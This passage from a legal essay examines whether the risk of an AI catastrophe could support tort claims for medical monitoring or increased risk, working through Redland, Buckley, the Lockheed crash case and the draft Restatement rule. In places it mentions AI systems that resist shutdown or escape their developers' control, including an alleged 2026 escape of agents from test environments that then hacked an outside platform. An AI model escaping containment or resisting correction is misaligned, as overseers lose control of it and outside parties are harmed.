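# Whether the catastrophe risk from frontier AI could satisfy tort claims for exposure to risk

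## What tort claims for exposure to risk require

A risk-exposure tort is a civil claim that gives people a remedy because someone has wrongfully put them at risk, before any physical injury appears. The main example is the medical monitoring claim, which makes a wrongdoer pay for tests to detect a disease that the wrongdoer has made more likely. American courts began to accept such claims in the 1980s, and most of the cases since have concerned landfills, asbestos, drugs and industrial chemicals. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies' work on their successors. Researchers and some developers have warned that these systems could kill anywhere from dozens of people to everyone alive. If they are right, people already bear that risk but have no injury to show a court. Whether they have a remedy in tort depends on what courts require of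 a risk-exposure claim.

### Present injury and the claims that do without it

Black's Law Dictionary, as reproduced by Jenkins Law Library, defines a tort as a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which a person may obtain a remedy, usually damages. A driver who runs a red light and breaks a pedestrian's leg has committed a tort. If the car misses, the driver may get a fine but owes the pedestrian nothing, however bad the driving was, because the pedestrian has no present injury. A present injury is physical harm that already exists and that the plaintiff can show.

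*The Restatement (Third) of Torts Proposes Abandoning Tort Law's Present Injury Requirement* (Schwartz and Appel, 2024) traces the injury requirement back more than 200 years. Schwartz and Appel practise at Shook, Hardy & Bacon, a firm known for defending companies, and argue one side of a dispute, but they take most of their reasons from judges. They argue that without the rule, some plaintiffs would sue too early, others would sue over an illness they will never get, and money and court time would go to healthy people ahead of sick ones. The Illinois Supreme Court relied on similar reasons in *Berry v. City of Chicago* (2020), when it dismissed a suit on behalf of the city's residents over lead from old water lines. "An increased risk of harm is not an injury," the court wrote, adding that the injury rule guards against "unlimited and unpredictable liability". The US Supreme Court had reasoned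 similarly in *Metro-North v. Buckley* (1997), a railway worker's asbestos case.

The rule has never applied to every tort. For example, a landowner can sue a trespasser who has done no damage. But in negligence, the tort of carelessness, the rule holds almost everywhere, with exceptions for only a few kinds of claim.

The first is medical monitoring. For example, if a town landfill leaks solvents into the wells, families who drank the water might sue for the cost of yearly cancer screening, as residents did in *Ayers v. Jackson Township* (New Jersey, 1987). The claim does not seek damages for cancer itself.

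In an enhanced-risk claim, the same families would ask for money for their greater chance of getting cancer. The federal appeals court for Pennsylvania drew the distinction in 1990, in words that the Pennsylvania Supreme Court later quoted with approval in *Redland Soccer v. Department of Army* (1997): plaintiffs in such a claim seek "compensation for the anticipated harm itself", reduced for the chance that the harm never comes. If the water added five percentage points to a person's chance of a cancer that would cost $2 million, the claim would be worth $100,000, payable now to someone who will most likely stay well. In 1996, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court had refused such damages to workers with asbestos-related thickening of the lining of the lungs, because it found them too speculative where no cancer was present, but in the same case it accepted claims for monitoring.

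Loss of chance comes from medical malpractice. For example, a doctor overlooks a tumour, and by the time it is found the patient's chance of survival has dropped from 40 percent to 25. The ordinary test of causation asks whether the mistake more likely than not caused the death. The patient would probably have died anyway, so the family would recover nothing under that test. Courts that recognise loss of chance award a share of the loss in proportion to the 15-point drop. Most of them require that the patient has died or got worse, so the claim relaxes the requirement to prove causation more than the requirement to prove injury.

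That makes loss of chance a poor fit for a catastrophe that has not happened. An enhanced-risk claim would fit in principle, but a court would have to put a dollar value on the catastrophe and multiply it by a probability. For a monitoring claim, a court has to estimate only the cost of watching for the harm. Courts have therefore found it the least speculative of the three, and its elements are the natural ones to test against AI.

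### The seven elements of *Redland*

From 1917 until the 1950s the US Army dumped waste on four or five acres of a depot near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, and then covered the landfill with soil and coal ash. It transferred the land to the local township in 1976, and township workers graded the site into a park. The Redland Soccer Club used the fields from 1982 until 1987, when the Army closed the park after its tests found metals and toxic organic compounds. Players and their families, the township workers and some neighbours sued for a fund to pay for periodic medical examinations. None of them alleged a physical injury. Two children who did allege injuries, one of them with leukaemia, brought a separate case.

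The Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that plaintiffs like these must prove seven things:

1. They had an exposure above normal background levels.
2. The exposure was to a proven hazardous substance.
3. The defendant's negligence caused it.
4. The exposure has significantly increased their risk of a serious latent disease, that is, one that appears only long afterwards.
5. A monitoring procedure exists that can detect the disease early.
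6. The monitoring differs from what doctors would normally recommend to someone without the exposure.
7. The monitoring is reasonably necessary by contemporary scientific principles.

Proof of these, the court observed, will naturally take expert testimony.

The sixth element decided the appeal. On the federal appeals court's reasoning, its purpose is to keep a polluter from having to pay for the routine health care of everyone nearby. If every adult should have a given test anyway, the polluter has not created the need for it. The plaintiffs' own expert, Dr. Susan Daum, had written that her proposed examinations were "not out of the ordinary", and the federal court had dismissed an earlier suit by the same plaintiffs because of that sentence. The state court instead looked at the tests she had recommended, which were a complete blood count, blood chemistries, a urinalysis and a chest x-ray.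 The Army's own expert had said that the American Cancer Society's guidelines included none of them. That was enough for the court to let the claim proceed towards trial.

Utah's high court and the federal appeals court had required plaintiffs to prove that early detection would help them because a treatment existed. Pennsylvania's high court dropped that condition so as not to penalise plaintiffs whose disease might become treatable later. But it limited the remedy, preferring a trust fund to a lump sum. The defendant finances the fund, which a court-appointed administrator manages, and it pays only for examinations that people actually undergo.

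The second element, exposure to a hazardous substance, has been a real barrier. In *Walter v. Magee-Womens Hospital* (2005), a Pennsylvania appeals court rejected medical monitoring for patients whose Pap smears a hospital had allegedly misread. Their claim of heightened risk was plausible, but nobody had exposed them to a hazardous substance. Florida's court of appeals, and high courts in other states that set out elements, have used the same phrase. A plaintiff who fears an AI model faces a harder version of the patients' problem, because software is not a substance in the sense those courts meant.

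### The American Law Institute's rule

The American Law Institute is a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. It publishes Restatements, which set out the common law (the law judges make case by case) as rules. A Restatement is not binding until a court adopts it, but courts often do. The 1965 section on products liability helped spread strict liability for defective products to nearly every state.

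The Institute began work on a medical monitoring rule in 2019. Its Reporters, the professors who draft the text, were Nora Freeman Engstrom of Stanford and Michael D. Green of Washington University in St. Louis, and their first draft, in 2020, would have let people recover without present harm only if the defendant's liability was "not indeterminate". Indeterminate liability, meaning liability to an unknown number of people for an unknown amount, was the main thing the courts that refused these claims had feared. No court had ever made its absence an element, though, and the Reporters, who conceded that the idea was novel, took it out. The version that members debated at the annual meeting in 2023 had five requirements, which K&L Gates' *American Law Institute Vote on Medical Monitoring Could Spur Increased "No-Injury" Claims* (2023) sets out in full:

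1. The defendant has exposed one or more people to a significantly increased risk of serious future bodily harm.
2. The defendant acted tortiously in doing so, that conduct is a factual cause of the need for monitoring, and the monitoring lies within the defendant's scope of liability (the range of harms that make the conduct wrongful in the first place).
3. Monitoring exists that makes faster detection and treatment of the harm both possible and beneficial.
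4. The monitoring differs from what doctors would normally recommend without the exposure.
5. The monitoring is reasonably necessary, by generally accepted medical practice, to prevent or mitigate the harm.

Much of this restates *Redland*. The important change is that the first requirement no longer includes a hazardous substance. In a comment to the draft, which Schwartz and Appel quote, the Reporters wrote that a plaintiff does not have to prove contact with anything "toxic or hazardous", only that wrongful conduct has raised the risk. Under this text the Pap smear patients would have had an argument, and so might people who fear an AI model. But the draft departs from the cases it is based on. According to a survey by James Beck, a member who opposed the rule, only Nevada allowed monitoring without injury outside toxic exposure.

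The draft's third requirement is stricter than *Redland* because treatment, as well as detection, must be possible and useful. A plaintiff at risk of an incurable disease could therefore meet the Pennsylvania test but fail the draft's.

The comments also partly define how large an increase in risk must be to warrant a remedy. They require no particular number, and doubling or tripling a risk can still be insignificant if the probability of harm "remains minuscule". In one of the draft's illustrations, a chemical raises a person's chance of cancer from 0.8 percent to 2 percent, which the Reporters placed well above what a plaintiff needs to get to a factfinder. Schwartz and Appel think the illustration undercuts the comment. The two are compatible if the test is the absolute probability after exposure, since 2 percent is not minuscule, but the comment doesn't specify where the threshold lies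 between a minuscule probability and 2 percent. The harm must also be serious, which rules out a suit over a heightened risk of male pattern baldness.

The Reporters also addressed the old worry about indeterminate liability in a comment. They suggested that a court *may* excuse a defendant who has put "a vast number of people" at risk if liability would be virtually unlimited, or if paying for tests would use up money needed by people who later fall ill. They admitted that existing cases give this little support. Such an exception would matter a good deal to an AI developer, whose potential plaintiffs could include everybody.

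In 2023, members of the American Law Institute voted down several amendments but ran out of time before they reached the rule itself. The Institute listed the failed amendments when it barred members from proposing them again the following year. One would have required a present injury, and another would have replaced the rule with a neutral description of each state's law. In 2024 the members approved Tentative Draft No. 3, whose first section is the medical monitoring rule, subject to amendments made at the meeting, according to the catalogue entry for the Institute's *Torts* volume on miscellaneous provisions. The 2024 draft tightened the wording but still allowed claims by people who are not ill. The increased risk must now be of "a particular serious future bodily harm", which may be a problem for AI cases. Lung cancer from asbestos fits that wording, but death by some unspecified means,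 caused by a system that does not exist yet, may not.

The members approved the whole volume on 19 May 2025, but the official text does not appear to have been published yet. Until it is, the approved drafts stand as the Institute's position and courts may cite them as such, according to the press release on the American Law Institute's *Torts* (2025) volume. In April 2026, the project page for the American Law Institute's *Torts* (2019) still listed preparation of the official text as "in progress". The summer 2026 issue of the Institute's newsletter, the *ALI Reporter* (2026), lists the volume among completed projects but announces only two others as newly on sale. It also lists a separate project on civil liability for artificial intelligence, which is still under way.

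### Three questions

The two lists overlap enough to reduce to three questions.

| Question | *Redland* (1997) | Draft Restatement rule (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Did the defendant expose the plaintiff to a known hazard? | Elements 1 and 2: above background, and a proven hazardous substance | Requirement 1: exposure to risk, with no need for a toxic agent |
| Did the plaintiff's risk rise significantly? | Element 4: a serious latent disease | Requirement 1: serious future bodily harm, with a probability that is not minuscule |
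| Does a useful monitoring or preventive measure exist? | Elements 5, 6 and 7: early detection, beyond ordinary care, reasonably necessary | Requirements 3, 4 and 5: the same, and treatment must help |

The table omits fault and causation. Both lists require wrongful conduct, which must be negligence in *Redland* but can be any tort in the draft. A plaintiff would also have to prove wrongful conduct after an actual catastrophe, so this requirement is not specific to claims for risk.

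The word "preventive" in the third question goes beyond both lists, which concern a doctor examining a patient. No examination of a plaintiff's body will give early notice of an AI catastrophe, so any useful measure would have to monitor the AI system or the company. No court has applied the *Redland* elements to an AI developer, so asking the question in this form extrapolates from cases about chemicals and drugs.

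### Where the states stand

US states disagree on whether to allow such claims without a present injury. K&L Gates counted 28 states against, 13 and the District of Columbia in favour to some degree, and nine with no clear position, while the Institute's table had 19 states against and 16 in favour. Some of the gap comes from differing definitions. K&L Gates counts Massachusetts among the 28 states against, but Jenner & Block's *Vermont Joins Growing Number of States Allowing Medical Monitoring* lists it as accepting such claims because its high court treats subcellular changes as enough of an injury.

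Recent state high court decisions have mostly rejected such claims. In 2023 the New Hampshire Supreme Court rejected medical monitoring claims from people allegedly exposed by a factory to PFOA, an industrial chemical, and the Delaware Supreme Court held that an increased risk of illness without physical harm is not an injury the law recognises. K&L Gates' count had implied, by elimination, that Colorado accepted such claims. But the law firm Dechert (2025) reports that on 30 October 2025 the Colorado Court of Appeals, a lower court, ruled in *Smith v. Terumo BCT* that increased risk alone does not give a plaintiff standing, the requirement that a person be affected in a way that entitles them to sue.

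Georgia's Supreme Court left open on 18 August 2026 whether the state allows medical monitoring at all (Alston & Bird, *Georgia Supreme Court Leaves Medical Monitoring Question Open*, 2026). K&L Gates had counted Georgia among the 28 refusals. The court was answering two questions from a federal court in a case about a toxic plume from a chemical plant. This is apparently the case on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's page *Bio Lab Inc. v. Tartt* (2026), in which the Chamber had urged the justices to require a present physical injury. Mealey's *Ga. High Court Clarifies Equitable Relief Without Opining On Medical Monitoring* (2026) reports that the absence of physical injury does not by itself rule out equitable relief (a court order or a supervised fund, as opposed to damages). The plaintiff still needs some "legally cognizable injury" and must show that ordinary damages would not be an adequate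 remedy. The decision leaves a narrow opening for plaintiffs with no symptoms, and its size depends on what besides bodily harm Georgia's courts will count as an injury.

### The catastrophes at issue

From here on, "AI catastrophe" means an event caused through AI whose harm ranges from dozens of deaths or a billion dollars of damage up to human extinction. The lower end follows California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or the model's use, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also happen in one of the ways the statute lists, which include expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful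 human oversight, and a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

The wider debate about frontier AI covers three main routes to catastrophe. An AI model could give someone without the necessary training the help needed to make and release a dangerous pathogen. Attackers using AI tools, or unsupervised AI agents, could disable the computer systems that run power grids, hospitals or water supplies. Developers could lose control of AI systems that pursue goals nobody intended and resist correction or shutdown.

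The size of the event matters as much to a tort claim as the route, and the range is wide enough that dozens of deaths, a million deaths, and extinction will serve as separate test cases. At a round figure of $5 million per wrongful death, fifty deaths come to $250 million, which a large developer could pay, and a tort suit after the event would work more or less as it does after a plane crash. A million deaths come to $5 trillion, which no insurer could cover, so most of the bereaved would go without compensation whatever a court decided. After extinction there would be no plaintiff and no court, so the only tort remedy that could have any effect is one a judge grants beforehand.

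## The argument that frontier AI risk can meet the elements

No article or court filing appears to have asked for such a remedy under the law of medical monitoring or enhanced risk. The nonprofits that sued five AI companies in November 2026 relied on a consumer-protection statute, as the title of Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) indicates. *The AI X-Risk Lawsuit Waiting to Happen*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers another possible basis for a suit, reckless endangerment, which is usually a crime. Its example is a driver who flees the police with an unwilling passenger, endangering the passenger's life whether or not the car crashes. The post's author had heard mostly pessimism about such a suit, and thinks the main obstacle is that American law favors stopping people from repeating conduct that has killed over speculating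 about what might kill.

Medical monitoring claims look more promising, because courts in at least a dozen states have allowed them for people who are not ill. The best case for extending them to AI combines a 1984 decision about a plane crash, a 2024 general defence of monitoring claims, and the observation that nobody could sue after a large enough catastrophe. Neither the decision nor the defence concerns AI, so applying them to AI is an extrapolation.

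### A plane crash instead of a chemical

*Redland* requires a hazardous substance, and an AI model is not one. A plaintiff's lawyer would therefore start with *Friends for All Children, Inc. v. Lockheed Aircraft Corporation* (1984), a case from the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., in which the danger came from an accident.

On 4 April 1975, a Lockheed C-5A Galaxy took off from Saigon with 301 passengers, most of them orphans bound for the United States. Fifteen minutes later a locking system failed, and the rear ramp and cargo doors fell off. The aircraft decompressed explosively and lost its oxygen. The pilot turned back and attempted a crash landing, but the plane broke apart on impact. Almost everyone in the cargo compartment died, while 149 of the 152 orphans in the troop compartment survived. Military doctors in San Francisco briefly examined the surviving orphans, most of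 them infants, before they went to their adoptive parents, about half of whom were European.

The children's representatives sued Lockheed, alleging that the decompression and crash had caused a developmental disorder that doctors then called minimal brain dysfunction. In 1979 Lockheed agreed not to contest liability, and in return the plaintiffs gave up punitive damages (money awarded beyond the plaintiff's loss to punish or deter). Each child still had to prove that the crash had caused an injury. Most of the American families eventually settled, for a total of $17 million, but at the end of 1983 about seventy foreign cases were still untried, and trying them could have taken years.

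Experts on both sides agreed that most if not all of the children needed thorough examinations without delay, and the trial court found that many of the alleged disorders could be treated adequately only if doctors caught them before adolescence. It ordered Lockheed to pay $450,000 into a fund for about forty children in France, where, unlike elsewhere in Europe, the public health service was unlikely to cover the tests. A guardian would submit a voucher for each expense, Lockheed could object, and a panel of experts would decide which further tests a child should have.

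Lockheed appealed, arguing that the law gave nobody a claim for merely being put at risk. Judge Kenneth Starr answered with a hypothetical in which Smith rides his motorbike through a red light and knocks down Jones, who lands on his head. Doctors recommend a battery of tests for internal injuries, the tests find nothing, and Jones sues for their cost. The court thought it clear that Smith should pay, because his carelessness had created a substantial expense that people do not accept as part of daily life. On this view the expense is itself the injury, since people have an interest in avoiding costly examinations just as they do in avoiding a broken leg. The court contrasted this with a claim for the increased risk itself, which it thought obviously speculative, and upheld the fund.

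The children had a claim, though no toxic agent had touched them, because a wrongful act had given identifiable people a need for particular tests. The kind of danger that created the need made no difference. The draft Restatement rule, which drops the hazardous substance requirement, is consistent with that reasoning.

It carries over most easily to harms well short of catastrophe. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a developer's test environment and breaks into a hospital's network. The hospital hires specialists to look for anything the agent left behind, and they find nothing. The hospital is in much the same position as Jones. Incidents of roughly this kind have happened. According to the complaint that Platkin LLP filed, hundreds of agents got out of OpenAI's supposedly protected environments in July 2026 and hacked an outside platform, and OpenAI discovered the hack only days later.

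The analogy is weaker for someone who fears a future pandemic that an AI model helps to cause. When the orphans sued, the crash was over, and the examinations looked for existing damage. The same is true of Jones's tests. The *Redland* plaintiffs faced a disease that might begin years later, but they had been in contact with a toxic substance. A plaintiff who fears an AI catastrophe needs a court to allow the claim without either a toxic substance or a completed accident, and neither decision goes that far.

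The facts of *Friends for All Children* were also unusual, because Lockheed had conceded liability, which an AI developer would be very unlikely to do. Starr stressed that the ruling on the fund was narrow, covering only a defendant whom a court had already held liable for the tests, in a case where waiting for trial would cause irreparable harm. The decision was also a federal court's prediction of what the local courts would hold.

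### Paying for tests as a way to limit the damage

The crash case is a precedent for paying healthy people's testing costs, but courts that require a present injury need a reason to follow it. *The Equity of Tort Claims for Medical Monitoring* (Geistfeld, 2024) offers one based on a rule those courts already apply.

Under the rule of avoidable consequences, an injured person cannot recover for harm that she could have avoided by reasonable effort or expense after the tort. If a careless driver gives a cyclist a deep cut and she refuses a cheap antibiotic, the driver does not have to pay for the infection that follows, but he would have had to pay for the antibiotic if she had taken it. Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, argues that a person who has taken a dangerous drug should likewise recover the cost of regular heart scans from the wrongdoer, because she too is spending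 a reasonable sum now to avoid a larger loss later.

Geistfeld answers courts that worry about indeterminate liability by arguing that a reasonable screening test lowers the defendant's expected liability. Suppose a company negligently exposes 1,000 people to a chemical, and ten of them will get a cancer that costs $2 million per case. Without screening, the company owes $20 million. If screening all 1,000 costs $2 million and early treatment halves the losses, it owes $12 million. If screening cost $12 million instead, the total would be $22 million, so the expense would be unreasonable and the company would not have to pay it. Geistfeld concedes that the defendant also pays to screen the 990 people who will never fall ill, but he thinks this is irrelevant if the purpose of the injury rule is to keep liability limited and predictable. He adds that the states that accept monitoring claims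 have not had a flood of them.

Asbestos litigation lends some support to the other worry behind the injury rule, that money spent on healthy people leaves less for sick ones. The litigation bankrupted numerous companies, and their trusts have paid claimants between 1.1 percent and just under 60 percent of the value of their claims. In *Buckley*, the railway worker sought $950 a year for 36 years, about $34,000 in all, when people injured by asbestos were settling with a group of manufacturers for about $12,500 on average. Geistfeld replies that severe bodily injury is irreparable and that courts of equity have long preferred preventing irreparable injury to compensating for it afterwards, so people who may get cancer later deserve the same protection as people who have it now. He would cap a monitoring award at what an injured person could collect from a bankrupt defendant, and subtract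 whatever health insurance covers.

He also considers the objection that tort law should leave purely financial losses to contract, since a buyer can bargain over who bears them. He answers that a buyer who doesn't know about a defect cannot bargain over the cost of watching for its effects. This answer is stronger for AI than for drugs, because many of the people an engineered pandemic would kill have never dealt with an AI developer.

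The claim about the total cost is harder to extend to AI. Suppose a developer's carelessness raises the chance of an event that kills a million people by one in ten thousand. At $5 million per death, the added expected loss is $500 million. If an outside monitoring programme at the company costs $50 million and removes a fifth of the added risk, it is a reasonable expense because it prevents $100 million of expected loss.

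But no developer could pay $5 trillion in damages for a million deaths. If this developer has $500 billion, its own expected liability from the added risk is only $50 million. The programme reduces that by $10 million but costs $50 million, so the developer's total costs rise. Monitoring substantially lowers a defendant's liability only where the defendant could pay for most of the harm. Beyond that point, nearly all the benefit goes to people who would never have collected their damages. The programme is still worth its cost to society, but a court could no longer justify it to the developer as a way to save money.

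The avoidable-consequences rule covers what victims themselves spend. A family can pay for a heart scan, but it cannot buy an inspection of an AI company, so a court would have to order the inspection or create a fund for it.

### Why the suit could not come later

An article in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, explains that tort law ordinarily gives AI developers a reason to be careful because they could face a costly judgment. That incentive depends on a judgment that someone can enforce. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), which draws lessons for AI from the nuclear industry, notes that a company's solvency limits its liability in practice, whatever the law provides. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in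 catastrophes too large for compensation to be feasible. In a November 2026 securities filing that Platkin LLP cites in the nonprofits' complaint, Anthropic admitted that the entire insurance industry may be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident.

The strength of this argument for allowing suits before the harm depends on the size of the event. It gives no special reason to allow them for an event that kills fifty people, since a large developer could pay the damages afterwards. After a million deaths, a company worth $500 billion could pay only about a tenth of the damages, even if the catastrophe had not reduced its value. Any suit over extinction would have to come before the harm, because no one would be left to sue afterwards.

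When money cannot repair a harm, courts can already issue an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something, and they can issue it early if a later award would not help. In *Friends for All Children*, Starr reasoned that a defendant already held liable should bear the risk of paying too much in advance, because otherwise the children might get their money "too late to be of any use". Damages for extinction would always come too late, because no one would be left to receive them.

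This argument shows when a plaintiff would have to sue, but not that anyone is entitled to. The crash case involved both liability and urgency, and urgency alone would not have been enough. The reasoning also applies to any sufficiently terrible harm, however unlikely. Someone who fears that a particle accelerator will destroy the Earth can say just as truthfully that he must sue now or never. So the timing argument helps a plaintiff only after she has shown that the risk is real and that the defendant wrongfully created it.

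Plaintiffs could also sue before a catastrophe over an injury that has already happened. Weil would award punitive damages in cases where AI has done some smaller harm, and set the amount to reflect the larger risk. His approach would fail only if no suitable smaller harm came before the catastrophe.

### What the argument assumes

The argument needs legal premises, which a judge can accept or reject without hearing witnesses, and factual premises, which require evidence about AI systems and the companies that build them.

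| Question | Legal premise | Factual premise |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful conduct | Developing or releasing a model can be a tort before it injures anyone | The developer omitted a precaution that a careful developer would have taken |
| Exposure | A person can be exposed to a hazard that is neither a substance nor nearby, even if everyone else is exposed too | Systems of this kind can cause the harm feared, and this developer's conduct puts the plaintiff in more danger than she would otherwise face |
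| Increase in risk | A small probability of an enormous harm can be significant enough, even if nobody can specify how the harm would happen | The developer has in fact raised the probability, and experts can estimate by how much |
| Remedy | A court may order monitoring of a system or a company instead of a patient | The monitoring would reveal trouble early enough for someone to prevent the harm |

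To show wrongful conduct, a plaintiff would ordinarily argue negligence, which requires naming a specific step the developer should have taken. "Not building the model" is unlikely to persuade a court. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* suggests instead using the doctrine that makes people who carry on unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting, liable even when they have been careful. Its author admits that the fit is uncertain, because courts have traditionally applied the doctrine to activities that threaten physical harm, and many cyber risks are financial. That objection would not apply to catastrophes that kill people. But the doctrine ordinarily imposes liability only after damage is done, so it helps a plaintiff suing before any harm less than it first appears. It would also not help under *Redland*, which requires negligence.

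To show an increase in risk, AI plaintiffs can cite numerical estimates of the danger that the heads of AI companies have given in public. The Army's neighbours in *Redland* had no such statements, and polluters usually deny that their chemicals are dangerous. The complaint that Platkin LLP filed quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as estimating a 25 percent chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". A judge might not treat such a remark as evidence of the risk that one company imposes on one plaintiff.

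The closest precedent for the remedy is *United States v. Price* (1982), which Starr cited. A company's landfill threatened Atlantic City's water supply, and the trial court refused to make the company fund a study of the danger because it regarded the money as a form of damages. The federal appeals court upheld the refusal but rejected that reasoning, describing such a study as a first step toward preventing injury. Testing an aquifer resembles inspecting an AI company more than an x-ray does, because it examines the source of the danger rather than the people at risk. However, the plaintiff in *Price* was the federal government, suing under environmental statutes that authorise such orders, and a private person suing in tort would have no statute to rely on.

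## The argument that the elements cannot be met and should not be stretched

Lawyers who defend the injury rule rely mainly on the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Metro-North Commuter Railroad Co. v. Buckley* (1997). The plaintiff lost even though he had worked in asbestos dust for about three years and his employer admitted negligence. Anyone who sues over an AI catastrophe that has not happened has a weaker case than he did.

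### Michael Buckley's checkups

Buckley was a pipefitter for Metro-North, a commuter railway in New York. Between 1985 and 1988, he spent about an hour each working day stripping insulation containing asbestos from pipes in the steam tunnels of Grand Central Terminal. Fans used to relieve the heat also spread the dust, and the workers came out so white with it that they became known as "the snowmen of Grand Central". Metro-North had learned of the asbestos by 1986 but did not tell the pipefitters until August 1987.

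Buckley had no symptoms. One of his experts estimated that the dust had added 1 to 5 percentage points to his risk of dying of cancer or another asbestos disease, and the other estimated 1 to 3. He sued under a federal statute that lets railway workers recover for injuries due to their employer's negligence, and his suit was the test case for up to 140 colleagues. He wanted damages for emotional distress and the cost of future checkups, which his medical expert estimated at $950 a year.

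All nine justices rejected the distress claim. Under the statute, a worker can recover for fright if a train narrowly misses him, but the majority would not extend this to a worker who learns that he may fall ill years later. A distress claim based on fear of a future AI catastrophe would also fail.

Seven justices also ruled against Buckley on the checkups. Justice Stephen Breyer's majority opinion gave mostly practical reasons. He thought juries would struggle to identify which tests went beyond those that doctors already recommend, and Buckley's own expert had conceded that the American Cancer Society recommended colon screening. An estimated 21 million Americans had been exposed to asbestos at work, and with other substances included, tens of millions of people might qualify for some kind of test. Breyer feared that such numbers could bring "unlimited and unpredictable liability" and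 use up money that seriously ill people needed. He contrasted Buckley's claim with settlements for people injured by asbestos, which averaged about $12,500, or $8,810 for nonmalignant illnesses.

The gap is smaller than these figures suggest. Buckley's $34,200 adds up 36 years of payments, and about $15,700 invested at 5 percent would cover them if prices stayed the same. The $34,200 was also his opening figure, which Metro-North had not yet had a chance to contest, whereas the settlements were what injured people accepted from one group of companies. But even $15,700 would have given Buckley, who was healthy, more than the average injured person received in the settlements.

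The ruling was also narrower than it is often taken to be. Breyer rejected an ordinary right to a lump sum, payable even if the worker's insurance would cover the tests. He noted that the state courts that allowed monitoring had suggested or imposed limits, such as supervised funds, and he declined to say whether the statute might permit a more limited remedy. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who dissented on this point with Justice John Paul Stevens, thought Buckley could ask for one when the case returned to the lower courts. She called the predicted flood of cases overblown, because few people could prove that their employer had negligently exposed them to a known hazardous substance and that this had substantially increased their risk of a grave disease. Her answer is little help to an AI plaintiff, since it depends on the elements that the plaintiff wants courts to relax.

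*Buckley* interprets a federal statute and does not bind state courts on their own law, but Schwartz and Appel show that state high courts often cite Breyer's reasons when they reject monitoring claims.

Breyer also weakened the best precedent for an AI claim by setting aside *Friends for All Children*, the plane crash case, because it involved a traumatic physical impact. On that reading, the orphans had a claim because they had been in a crash, so someone whom an AI system has never touched would not have one. Kenneth Starr, who wrote the 1984 opinion, had since left the bench and signed a brief for the American Insurance Association urging the justices to rule against Buckley.

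### Chicago's water pipes

Starr treated the cost of tests as an injury in its own right. The four justices who took part in the Illinois Supreme Court's decision in *Berry v. City of Chicago* (2020) rejected that view.

Until 2008 about 80 percent of Chicago's residential service lines, the pipes that connect a house to the water main, were made of lead. The city treats its water with a chemical that coats the inside of these pipes, but construction work can damage the coating. From 2008 the city replaced water meters and more than 900 miles of mains, and for the first five years it told residents only that their water might be shut off temporarily. In January 2016 a routine checkup found raised lead in the blood of Gordon Berry's two-year-old granddaughter, who lived with him. Tests of his tap water found as much as 30.8 parts per billion of lead, about twice the level at which the federal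 regulator recommends action. But the girl had since moved out, and Berry did not allege that anyone still in the household was ill. He and another resident asked for a trust fund to pay for blood tests across the affected areas.

Chief Justice Anne Burke wrote that almost anything people do puts others at some risk, and that tort law mainly exists to compensate those whom a risk actually hurts, not to punish people for creating it. She quoted Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote in 1881 that the law compensates for injuries "not because they are wrong, but because they are harms". The plaintiffs conceded that increased risk alone could not support a claim for damages, but argued that their need for tests was an injury. Burke replied that they needed tests only because of the increased risk, so they were describing the same thing in other words.

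Her reasoning would also defeat Jones's claim in Starr's example, where a motorbike knocks him down and tests find nothing. Jones too needs tests only because of a risk. If he had broken his wrist, Illinois would let him recover damages for the risk of a later head problem. So a person's right to recover for a risk can depend on having an unrelated injury. The rule is easy to apply, but hard to defend as a way of deciding who has lost something.

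An AI plaintiff would have an even weaker claim under the Illinois reasoning than Jones and the Chicago residents, who at least had tests to pay for. Someone who fears an AI catastrophe has no testing expense to claim as her injury, because no test of her body would help, so she has to claim that the risk itself is the injury.

### Liability to eight billion people

Courts worried about unlimited liability before monitoring claims existed. In 1931, in a case about a careless audit, the New York judge Benjamin Cardozo refused to make accountants liable for negligence to every stranger who might rely on their figures. A business that faces indeterminate liability cannot insure against it or decide how much care is worth taking, and the penalty may be out of all proportion to the fault. An airline may owe a billion dollars after a crash, but that liability is not indeterminate, because the airline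 can count the passengers.

Appel and Behrens (2020), in *American Law Institute Proposes Controversial Medical Monitoring Rule*, quote the comment in which the Restatement's Reporters explained their requirement that liability not be indeterminate. A defendant who had put a vast number of people at risk would escape liability by showing that the liability would be "highly unpredictable and virtually unlimited". The defendant would also escape if the claims were likely to exceed its resources and insurance and so leave meaningfully less for people who later fell ill. The Reporters changed the wording to "neither wholly indeterminate nor overwhelming" in 2021 and later dropped the requirement.

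Schachtman Law's *American Law Institute* (2021), a blog post critical of the draft, makes a practical objection to the requirement. If the first case to reach court is one person's claim for a few tests, the company has no obvious way to prove that everyone else's claims will add up to unlimited liability. An AI company would not have that difficulty, because if the plaintiff has a claim based on a risk she shares with everyone alive, eight billion other people have the same claim.

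No court has applied the abandoned requirement to an AI developer, but a claim for money would almost certainly have failed it. Paying each of the world's 8 billion people the $950 a year at issue in Buckley would cost the developer $7.6 trillion annually. Even one dollar each would total $8 billion, and a dollar would not buy anyone any protection.

The requirement would have barred payments to each person, but not necessarily an order for a single monitoring programme. If an outside inspection of the company costs $50 million, the company pays that much whether one person sues or everyone does, although the number of people at risk affects how much good the inspection does. But people in fifty states, and in other countries, could each ask for their own version of the programme, and the number of courts would make the cost unpredictable again.

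### Money for the injured

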